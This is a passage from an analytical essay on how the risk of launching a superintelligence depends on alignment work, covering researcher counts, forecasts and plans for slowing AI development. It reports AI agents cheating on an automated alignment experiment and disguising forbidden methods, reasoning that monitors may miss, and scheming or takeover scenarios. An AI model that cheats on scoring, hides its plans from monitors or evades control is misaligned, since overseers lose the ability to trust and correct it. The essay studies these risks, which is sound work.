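After ten years the four curves are within three points of each other, far less than the uncertainty in anyone's estimate of the risk today, so even a decade of careful estimates could not show which curve was right. For a delay of a few years, the first-year rate matters much more than the curve's shape. Claims that alignment will be solved in fifty years, or that a century of work would make superintelligence safe, depend almost entirely on which curve is chosen, and nobody yet has good evidence for that choice.

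## What counts as alignment work and how fast it accumulates

How fast the risk falls in a given year depends on how much alignment work people do and how much that work helps. The straight line and the exponential curve ignore both factors because they use only calendar time. The difficulty model uses researcher-years, and Jones uses money. All three are proxies for the quantity that matters, the stock of results that would still hold for a superintelligence.

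Nobody can count those results before a superintelligence exists, so we have to use one of the substitutes. A person choosing a launch date wants to compare calendar years, but a year in which thirty people work on the problem should lower the risk less than a year in which six hundred do.

Funding pays for both salaries and computers, but it is hard to tell how much of it goes to alignment work. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and that it will advance AI's capabilities while keeping safety ahead. Anthropic advertises salaries of $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026, *성능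 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*). At $400,000 each, $8 billion would pay for 20,000 researcher-years, several times as much alignment research as people have ever done. Counting all of that money as alignment work would therefore outweigh everything else in the total, but leaving it out would omit any safety research the company does.

### Counting the researchers

In 2022 McAleese also estimated the size of the field, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He listed organizations and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, counting two half-time workers as one. His sources were staff pages, people who worked at the organizations, names on publications, and LinkedIn. He estimated 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and 86 people in non-technical work such as policy, and rounded these to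 300 and 100. The largest entry was "other", 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but didn't work at any organization on the list.

McAleese repeated the count in 2025 and found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. The technical field had doubled in three years, growing 26% a year. The curves he fitted to the longer history give 28% a year in the first count and 21% in the second. Part of this difference comes from how he estimated staff numbers for earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that each organization had grown steadily from nothing since its founding. In 2025 he seems to have given each one its current staff from the start, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow.

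If the number of researchers has always grown at a steady continuous rate ρ and there are now N of them, the total work so far is

$$W = \int_{-\infty}^{0} N e^{\rho s}\,ds = \frac{N}{\rho}$$

With growth of 25% a year, ρ is ln 1.25, or 0.223, so the total is about 4.5 years of work at the current staffing level. The table starts from 600 technical researchers in September 2025 and applies the 25% growth rate to earlier and later dates.

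| Date | Technical researchers | Researcher-years so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50 | 230 |
| 2018 | 130 | 560 |
| 2022 | 310 | 1,400 |
| September 2025 | 600 | 2,700 |
| October 2026 | 760 | 3,400 |

The total doubles every 3.1 years. With growth of 21% a year, the total would be 3,900 and would double every 3.6 years. With growth of 28%, it would be 3,200 and would double every 2.8 years. The figures in the early rows may be too high. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) gives about 100 researchers for 2018, but McAleese also collected estimates of about 30 for 2017 and 50 for 2020. Those lower figures suggest only 400 researcher-years of work before 2022, which would make today's total about 2,400.

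On any of these versions, most alignment research is very recent. About 60% of the 3,400 researcher-years date from after August 2022, when McAleese put the risk at 50%. On the logarithmic curve from the earlier example, where each tenfold increase in work removes 25 points of risk, the work done since then would have lowered the risk by about 10 points, compared with four points on his own straight line.

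The total also limits what someone can believe about the difficulty of alignment, given their estimate of today's risk. The example assumed that the problem needs between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. With 3,400 done, that range implies a risk of 87%. Someone who thinks today's risk is 50%, and whose uncertainty about the difficulty also spans four orders of magnitude, would need a range centred on the work already done, from 34 to 340,000 researcher-years. If the field grew 25% a year, reaching the upper end would take about 21 years, and the field would by then have 76,000 people.

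These figures depend on who counts as a researcher. McAleese counted people at organizations known for AI safety, which misses many academics who do similar work but don't call it AI safety. One reader pointed out that the 2025 list omitted many Chinese groups and gave his own centre 10 technical researchers when it had about 18. Other entries were probably too high, because some institutes on the non-technical list also study unrelated questions.

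Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a newer count, from March 2026. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's 2025 list has 85 technical researchers at the first three companies and none at xAI. Glass.ai used a much broader definition that included people who secure systems or protect users' mental health, outsiders who report flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. Three of the companies still said its figure was too low, but they declined to give their own.

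Other indicators are also hard to interpret. According to Segye Ilbo, LinkedIn said in October 2026 that demand for AI safety staff had risen by 91% in a year, but LinkedIn's category includes policy and product work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of companies' research that concerns safety, but its author warns that this share may be a poor guide to what people want to know.

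A constant undercount does less harm than a change in coverage. If McAleese missed half the field every year, the true total would be twice as large but would double just as quickly, and the speed of the decline on the logarithmic curve depends only on the doubling time. But if companies start calling existing staff "safety" staff, the field will seem to grow even though nobody is doing additional work.

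### Early work and late work

A researcher-year from 2012 counts as much in the total as one from 2026, although the two may differ greatly in value. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one reason, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to reduce it. He imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that a different part of the problem was critical, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

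Some early work avoids this problem. Changing a field's direction, training people and recruiting them all help more the sooner they happen. Ord suggested that an hour spent on building a movement might produce a hundred hours of labour later, and that such work could be worth ten times as much when done early. The contributions of two people working in the same year could therefore differ a hundredfold. He also noted that the categories overlap, because early technical research can show whether a risk is credible and earn the academic respect that attracts more researchers. Much of the alignment research from before 2014 may have mattered mainly in this way.

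Discounting that early research to a tenth of its value lowers the total by only 6%, since only about 230 of the 3,400 researcher-years date from before Ord wrote. The value of the past four years' research matters more, and it depends on the launch date. A superintelligence built today would presumably come from today's methods, so research on current language models would be as relevant as it can ever be. A superintelligence built in 2045 might work quite differently, and Ord's discount could then apply to most of what researchers are now doing. Calculating P(t) by adding up each year's work without discounting older work will therefore give results that are too optimistic for distant launches.

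The same consideration makes late work valuable, and Bostrom's burst of progress after AGI arrives is the extreme case.

### Research that takes years however many people do it

Ord mentions a complication he calls serial depth. Some research may have to be done in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. In 2022 Soares argued that this is the main obstacle in alignment, and he used a toy model to explain why.

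In his model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, where each step depends on the one before. Four people can work through the chains while another 36 finish everything else in the same 25 years. Adding more researchers saves no time. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too short to finish the chains, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

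Researcher-years are a misleading measure in such a world. The field has already put in 3,400, more than three times the 1,000 in the model, but a chain begun in 2015 would still have fourteen years to go. Soares also supposed that only a tenth of the people would do the parallel work correctly, and only half of the time, so the 900 useful years would take 18,000 years of employment. At that rate, the 3,400 researcher-years so far amount to about 170 useful ones.

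He thinks many people can fairly easily divide up the work of studying how existing models behave, but not the work of developing the right concepts for thinking about minds. He observes that in mathematics and physics, a generation often grows up with slightly wrong concepts before somebody replaces them, and that a field that needs to replace its concepts three times can't do so in five years.

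Extra people could still help in a way the toy model leaves out. Nobody knows which chain leads to a solution, and a larger field can start more chains, so it is more likely to start the one that works. This makes success more likely by the end of the 25 years without shortening that time.

The argument is weakest on the length of the chains, which Soares supports only with historical analogies. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of anything else on his list, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. If the chains were three years long, today's field would have nearly enough people and time, and counting researcher-years would again be a reasonable guide.

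If Soares is even partly right, we should consider a project's effect on the launch date when we evaluate it. Suppose a project lowers the risk by half a point at every date but also makes models more capable and brings superintelligence forward by a year. If a year of everybody else's work would have lowered the risk by two points, the project raises the risk at launch by a point and a half. Some alignment work could have this effect because it makes models more useful.

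### What AI labour changes

AI systems might shorten even long chains, because they can think faster than people. They can't speed up everything in proportion, since an experiment that requires a month of training still takes a month. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that progress also depends on "parallelization technology", meaning ways to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. If such tools are scarce, more labour adds little. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents.

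Companies are nevertheless counting on AI to do much of the alignment research, partly because they fear that human researchers won't keep up with systems that improve themselves. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think the field is ready to align AI smarter than people. According to Transformer, he hopes instead for something "much easier": a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

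The most detailed test so far is an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026. They had AI agents search for training methods that would correct ten failures in small language models:

- sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- obedience to instructions hidden in documents or data (prompt injection)
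- power seeking
- deception
- claims that the given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- concealed uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. A monitor then checked the code. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed:

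$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

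The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that these methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The methods also improved scores on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the check on side effects was fairly weak, because it could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions dropped in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

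Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods. Each had at least a year of technical experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on their proposals and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

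Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the one with the highest score, which partly rewards luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The experiment is good evidence that AI can produce and test many promising methods, but much weaker evidence that it has better ideas than people.

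The difference is clearest in cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. At $4 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours costs $8,000, and matching all the hours humans have spent on alignment research would cost about $27 million, plus the cost of the computers for the experiments. That $27 million clearly would not buy as much safety as everything the field has done. Once AI does a substantial share of the research, progress has to be measured by results instead of hours of labour.

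### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that looking at the results may not be enough. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. Training an AI to produce research that people approve of removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Other sciences correct such errors by trying things out, but in alignment the trial that exposes the error could be the launch of a misaligned superintelligence.

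Combining evidence is another of these tasks. Suppose five tests would each miss a misaligned system 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five miss it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If they share a blind spot, all five could miss it 30% of the time. Copies of one AI model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand studies by those copies may provide little more assurance than one. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this could happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research.

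An AI might also cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a method it knew was against the rules. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but says future models may not. Anthropic has also found that groups of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which is worrying if AI labour is so productive because agents work in groups.

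### Whether fixing today's models helps

Chen and colleagues chose failures people already know how to measure. A later title of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result more exactly. How much this kind of work lowers the risk from superintelligence depends on how much of that risk comes from failures researchers can already measure. Suppose the risk is 50% and new methods remove 85% of the part that comes from these failures. The risk then falls to about 46% if that part is a tenth of the total, and to about 29% if it is half.

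Those who think the share is large expect progress to be gradual. Leike argues, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. If each model differs only a little from the last, an unfamiliar failure will first appear in a mild form, and researchers can build a benchmark for it and train it away. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

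This is encouraging, but the score came from simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive lengthy further training on other tasks, which developers would do to make the model more capable. A superintelligence would also differ much more from today's models than Opus 4.8 does from Sonnet 5. Handing over from each model to the next could bridge that gap, but errors would accumulate. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten in a row have about a 60% chance.

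None of the benchmarks in the experiment would expose a system that behaves well only until it can take control. Reducing sycophancy or privacy violations doesn't directly address this harder problem, but it may help indirectly, since an AI that reports its results honestly is a better assistant for research on it. Such work should therefore count as alignment work, but with much less weight. Someone who expects superintelligence to emerge gradually from current models should give it more weight than someone who doesn't.

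### Why the risk could rise

Every curve in the previous section falls or stays level, on the assumption that people who know more about alignment will launch a safer system. P(t) could still rise, because it also depends on what kind of system people build and who builds it.

Methods can stop working as models become more capable. For example, developers have begun to find the written reasoning of newer models harder to monitor. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable systems to have more ways of being misaligned, which gives researchers more to test for. If a tenth of the stock of alignment knowledge became obsolete every year and the field stayed at 760 people, the useful stock would level off a little above 7,000 researcher-years, and each year's research would then only replace what had been lost. The risk would go up if much more than a tenth became obsolete at once, for instance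 because developers switched to a new type of AI.

Competition can also cancel out progress. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that rivalry between developers could make it harder to prioritize safety. A company in a close race may not use the methods researchers have developed, particularly if they make its model slower or delay its release. McAleese adds that war or worsening relations between the great powers could intensify such a race and make it harder for countries and companies to cooperate.

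McAleese also worries that if computers keep improving while nobody builds a superintelligence, more and more groups will be able to afford to build one. Small groups may have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to find, and each additional group makes coordination harder. In the worst case he considers, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Large companies could reduce this danger by buying enough hardware to stay well ahead of everyone else, but that might bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for alignment work. He suggests that slowing hardware progress might be better, though chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

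A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a superintelligence built today would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if a careful developer built it and 80% if a careless one did, and there is a 90% chance that the developer would be careful. The total risk is 35%. Ten years of research lower the two risks to 20% and 75%, but by then cheap hardware has reduced the chance of a careful developer to 50%. The total risk is now 47.5%, even though the research has made both kinds of developer safer.

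Whether this happens depends on the reason for the delay. If governments agree to wait and control the supply of advanced chips, the number of possible builders may stay small, and a launch in 2036 could be much safer than one today. If superintelligence arrives in 2036 only because it was hard to build, it will follow ten years of racing and falling hardware prices.

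## Published estimates that vary with the amount of preparation

Most published forecasts give one number, such as Ord's 10%. That number assumes a single amount of alignment work, so it can't show how much alignment work changes the risk. To measure this effect, we need the same person's estimates for at least two amounts of preparation. Comparing a pessimist's figure for a rushed launch with an optimist's figure for a careful one would mostly measure how much the two people disagree.

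### Five plans, from ten years to almost nothing

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five levels of political will to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, and the safety effort each would allow. He uses "handoff" to mean the point at which people entrust AI systems with work that humans previously did or closely supervised.

| Plan | Who acts | Time or effort available | How they use it |
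|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time | Focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead time | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't support it | A limited share of the company's computers | Getting research out of the AIs and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
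| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort | Trying to raise political will |

He puts the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. The odds of a takeover, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, are 3 to 1 under Plan E and about 1 to 13 under Plan A, which is lower by a factor of 40. Odds are useful here because percentage points make progress at low risks look small. For example, reducing the risk from 25% to 10% divides the odds by three, just as reducing it from 75% to 50% does, even though the reduction is 15 points instead of 25.

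Developers under Plan E would still have everything that researchers had learned by then, so the 75% is more like a starting risk than a no-work risk. However, it is a forecast for whenever sufficiently capable AI arrives, rather than for a launch in October 2025, when Greenblatt wrote. It is also the risk of takeover rather than extinction. If his 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone applied under every plan, the risk of extinction would be about 2% under Plan A and 19% under Plan E.

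The lead times are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The geometric midpoint is about 4 months for Plan C's range and about 21 months for Plan B's, while Plan A allows 120 months. Plan B therefore has about five times as much time as Plan C, and Plan A has about six times as much as Plan B. If only time mattered and its returns were logarithmic, moving from Plan C to Plan B should remove about as much risk as moving from Plan B to Plan A.

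A government that could win ten years by negotiating with its rivals could probably also lower the risk in other ways, such as inspecting laboratories, keeping stolen models out of circulation and making a reckless company stop. If the whole fall from 75% to 7% came from ten years of research, the risk would be falling by 21% a year, twice the rate that Bostrom calls moderate. If careful and competent developers would already lower the risk to 35% (an invented figure) with no extra time, the ten years would account only for the fall from 35% to 7%, or 15% a year. We can't tell from the two published endpoints which rate is closer to the truth.

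The step from Plan E to Plan D comes closest to isolating the effect of alignment work, because it mainly adds a few people doing that work. Moving from D towards A also adds time, money and authority. Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly try to advance Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. His conclusion is consistent with the large gap between E and A, because the value of working towards a plan also depends on how likely the plan is to happen and how much anyone can change that likelihood.

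A 75% risk of takeover with almost no dedicated effort leaves a 25% chance of avoiding one, far higher than MIRI would estimate. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* gives a similar estimate in words, a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover even if safety efforts hardly grow.

### With and without the alignment community

An older exercise addressed alignment work more directly. *AGI Predictions* (2020), posted that November on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, let any reader record probabilities by clicking on a scale. One question was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if everyone then working on alignment continued. Another was whether it would do so "without additional intervention from the AI Alignment research community". Respondents were to imagine that on 20 November 2020 everyone in that community stopped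 all work directly intended to improve AI safety. Its members could still make AI safer by accident, but no more than other AI researchers did.

One respondent put the risk at 40% if the community continued and 70% if it stopped, then lowered the 70% to 60% after noticing that only the current community would stop. The respondent thought the community was far too small for the problem but was probably picking "a good amount of low-hanging fruit", so its absence would make a significant difference.

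Both numbers allow for the possibility that nobody builds AGI. The same respondent listed an AI winter (a long loss of interest and funding), a totalitarian world government and unexpected technical difficulty among the reasons it might never arrive. If the chance that somebody builds it were 80%, the risks given that it is built would be 50% and 75%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 25, but the proportional reduction would still be a third. The 75% would be roughly a starting risk for November 2020, since it holds the community's knowledge fixed from then on. It would be slightly too low, because everybody else could go on learning until the launch.

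Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now forecasts AI developments, put the risk at 53% with the community and 93% without it. Another participant calculated that, if the problem was real and nobody else would solve it, these figures implied the community had a 43% chance of doing so (0.40 ÷ 0.93), while all other reasons for a good outcome had a combined chance of only 7%. The participant found this hard to believe, because anyone who builds AI has to make it do roughly what people want, and if the problem was tractable enough for a small community to have such a good chance, other researchers should have had a fair chance too.

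Kokotajlo replied that he had answered quickly and might have made a silly mistake, but on reflection he kept the 7%. He thought that without the community, fewer and less capable people would work on the problem, and they would do it half-heartedly. He was less sure of the 53%, which he said might be too optimistic. He also argued that OpenAI and DeepMind took safety "mildly seriously" partly because members of the community worked there. This partly answers the objection, since a small group can matter a great deal if it changes what larger organizations do. His 40-point gap therefore includes the community's influence over companies as well as its research results.

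The exercise was informal in other ways. Respondents could see earlier answers before giving their own, which one reader warned might sway them. Another found that he had misread the question about the community and lowered his answer. One person entered 85% for a catastrophe with the community still at work, when the next-highest answers were 80% and 76%, and wondered why everyone was so optimistic. Someone else used the rules of probability to calculate a fourth answer from three of their others, and got 47.6% where intuition had suggested 41%. An error of that size, 6.6 points, would matter little to the 40-point gap but would be about a third of the other respondent's 20-point gap.

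### Moving superintelligence from 2030 to 2040

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. In July 2026 the group published a sequel, *AI 2040*, about how to avoid such a disaster. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the sequel a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

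*AI 2040* calls its recommended course Plan A, like Greenblatt's, but its other letters don't match his exactly. Plan D is the default, in which companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C the United States slows down only as far as its lead over China allows, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S shuts down the development of new AIs.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Even under Plan A, he cites about a 15% chance of "total catastrophe". If the default risk is 50%, the lowest figure compatible with his words, Plan A lowers the risk by 35 percentage points and divides the odds by nearly six. However, the two estimates may not cover the same outcomes. "Total catastrophe" could include a world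 war or a dictatorship in which the AIs stay under control. If it does, Plan A would lower the risk of AIs turning on people by more than 35 points.

The authors give something like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. On these numbers, the possibility of Plan A lowers the overall risk by just 2 to 7 percentage points, and Kokotajlo accordingly expects people not to solve the problem in time. His 2020 answer of 53% also assumed that the alignment community would keep working, so his figure for the default path has stayed above half even though the field has since grown several times over. The work may still have helped, because an estimate that already allows for future work should stay the same if that work goes about as well as expected.

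### Why ten years might be enough

Kokotajlo argues that a few months would almost certainly be too short. Researchers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat a training run with a different design. They also couldn't rely on fixing failures as they appeared, because a scheming AI would hide its aims.

Safer methods may also be slower. In Kokotajlo's example, a model that reasoned in its own internal representations might be five times as efficient as one that reasoned in readable text. A company in a race would be tempted to switch to the more efficient method, but one with more time could keep the readable text. Extra time would also let developers clean their training data, which now includes some programming tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. In both cases, the delay lowers the risk without new research, by letting developers use precautions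 they already know about.

He doubts that a decade of human research would be enough. His hope is that AIs will do most of it, in four steps:

1. Developers build strong control systems, in which AIs from different companies watch one another and testers constantly try to get past the monitors.
2. With those in place, they experiment with training until they have AIs about as good as top human experts that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation.
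3. Capabilities stop rising in the mid-2030s, and vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment.
4. The AIs design systems whose safety people can understand much better, or even prove.

Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion such AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work a year, so they would finish the earlier example, which needs at most 10 million researcher-years, in under an hour. Even Soares's 25-year chains would take three months at 100 times human speed, as long as no step had to wait for a slow experiment. The plan therefore probably won't fail for lack of labour. The greater dangers are that people misjudge in the second step how far they can trust the AIs, or that the copies share a blind spot.

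Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so people would launch in 2040 only if they believed they were ready. The 15% is therefore not P(t) for a launch in 2040. A commitment to launch that year regardless of the research results would carry a higher risk.

The authors expect conditions to get worse eventually, so they don't simply recommend waiting longer. Alexander (2026) explains why in *Introducing Plan A*. (He wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't listed as an author.) Agreements collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did within a few years. Inspectors might find only 98.5% of existing AI chips, and the group calculates that a government hiding the other 1.5% could use them to start its own rapid advance after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually an ordinary university's computers could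 train a dangerous AI. These are reasons to think the risk at launch would fall for a decade or two and then rise again, however much alignment research people did.

The group has also tried the plan in tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. Of about 100 games, around ten began with a provisional agreement on something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without making research transparent, and learned little about alignment. In each, a new administration then raced to superintelligence and lost control. The games are useful for finding political weaknesses like this one, but they provide little evidence about how likely misalignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned.

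### Would the decade be safe?

In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that controlling data centres isn't enough, because if researchers can still publish, somebody may discover a learning algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted penalties for spreading new knowledge about AI, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish their research methods. Discovering such an algorithm would cut the plan's decade short and prevent most of what the plan would otherwise achieve.

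One participant pointed out in reply that Plan A does include significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make a breakthrough by a small laboratory less likely. One author answered that secrecy would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. The reader's alternative, in which American and Chinese officials would watch each other's laboratories, also has a practical difficulty, because both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm and either could then run it in secret.

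The reader, who had only skimmed the scenario, put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the leading laboratories carried on roughly as they have, and the chance of extinction within three years at 95% even if no one but Washington and Beijing had the efficient algorithm. For someone with these views, a decade of regulated research would lower the risk very little, and only ending that research would help much. Another participant thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to spend the time making people more intelligent. Kokotajlo replied that an increase in intelligence large enough to transform the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years.

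Others would slow AI down by restricting the supply of computers rather than improvements in algorithms. One participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had some sympathy for the idea, because a stock of new computers would make any later race faster if the agreement collapsed. Plan A deals with this by making new data centres easy to destroy. But Kokotajlo thinks new designs are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, and that plentiful computing power makes safety easier. A safe method that needs ten times as much computing is practical if the supply grows tenfold in a year or two, but otherwise it slows everything down by a factor of ten.

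The shape of the curve depends on which side of this dispute is right. If danger comes mainly from unfamiliar designs, ten years spent on better algorithms could make much of the alignment work obsolete, but the work would still apply if those years went into building bigger computers.

### Early or late, fast or slow

Forecasters can also condition on when or how quickly AI develops, without specifying a plan. *AGI Predictions* asked for the risk of catastrophe if AI arrived gradually, with the world economy doubling over four years before it ever doubled in one, and if it arrived suddenly, with the one-year doubling coming first. One respondent objected that AI might kill everyone before the economy had grown that much. If people survived even a few years alongside AI capable of such growth, the respondent said, the problem was probably easier than expected. So a lower risk in the gradual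 case could reflect both the benefit of having more time and the evidence that gradual growth gives about how hard the problem is.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used the same approach for a political danger. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. If AI progress was rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian, bringing the total to four or more. Experts were more worried under faster progress, but authoritarianism is not an existential catastrophe, and the forecast depended on how fast AI progressed rather than on when superintelligence was launched.

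Forecasts for different arrival dates would be hard to interpret even if they were about catastrophe, because the risk also depends on why superintelligence arrives later. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 60% for an arrival in 2030. For an arrival in 2040, suppose it is 20% if governments slowed down deliberately and 50% if the technology proved difficult while companies kept racing. If difficulty is the reason in four cases out of five, the overall risk for 2040 is 44% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50%). Comparing 60% with 44% would suggest that ten more years lower the risk by 16 percentage points, but a deliberate slowdown would lower it by 40. Greenblatt's plans avoid part of this problem because they specify why there is more time.

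### How far the estimates agree

The table puts the four pairs of estimates together. Kokotajlo's default figure for 2026 is the lowest that fits his statement.

| Source of the estimates | Less preparation | More preparation | Fall in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in 2020 | 60% (community stops) | 40% (community continues) | 20 | 2.3 |
| Kokotajlo in 2020 | 93% (community stops) | 53% (community continues) | 40 | 12 |
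| Greenblatt in 2025 | 75% (Plan E) | 7% (Plan A) | 68 | 40 |
| Kokotajlo in 2026 | at least 50% (default) | about 15% (Plan A) | at least 35 | at least 6 |

In all of these estimates, preparation lowers the risk considerably, but the reductions aren't comparable. The 2020 pairs concern the future work of one small community, while the later ones concern what governments and companies do over a decade. Greenblatt's gap is larger than Kokotajlo's in 2026 partly because it starts from Plan E, in which almost nobody tries, whereas the default path in *AI 2040* presumably includes the safety work that companies would do anyway.

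The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. Two of the four pairs come from the same man, and all of them come from people who take part in the same online discussions and have read many of the same arguments. People who think AI is harmless rarely publish a risk for each amount of preparation, so there is no estimate of how preparation changes the risk for someone who starts at 2%.

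Nobody has checked any of these estimates against an outcome. Alexander praises Kokotajlo's accuracy in predicting AI developments between 2021 and 2025, but being good at forecasting what AIs can do doesn't show that he can forecast whether they would take over. We would learn little even from a launch. Suppose we thought it equally likely that the true risk under Plan E was 25% or 75%. If the world followed Plan E and survived, the probability that the risk had been 75% would fall only from 50% to 25%. The estimates for the other four plans would remain untested.

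## When an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough

A very uncertain estimate can still be good enough for a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. McAleese uses this reasoning to defend his estimate of a 50% risk in August 2022. He argues that existential risks differ from one another by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth is enough to compare them. On his view, it wouldn't matter much if the true starting risk had been 5%. He makes the same argument about his rate of progress, a straight-line fall in risk of one percentage point a year.

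### A year of research against a year of other dangers

McAleese compares the benefit of one more year of alignment work with the added risk of spending another year exposed to dangers that an aligned superintelligence could remove.

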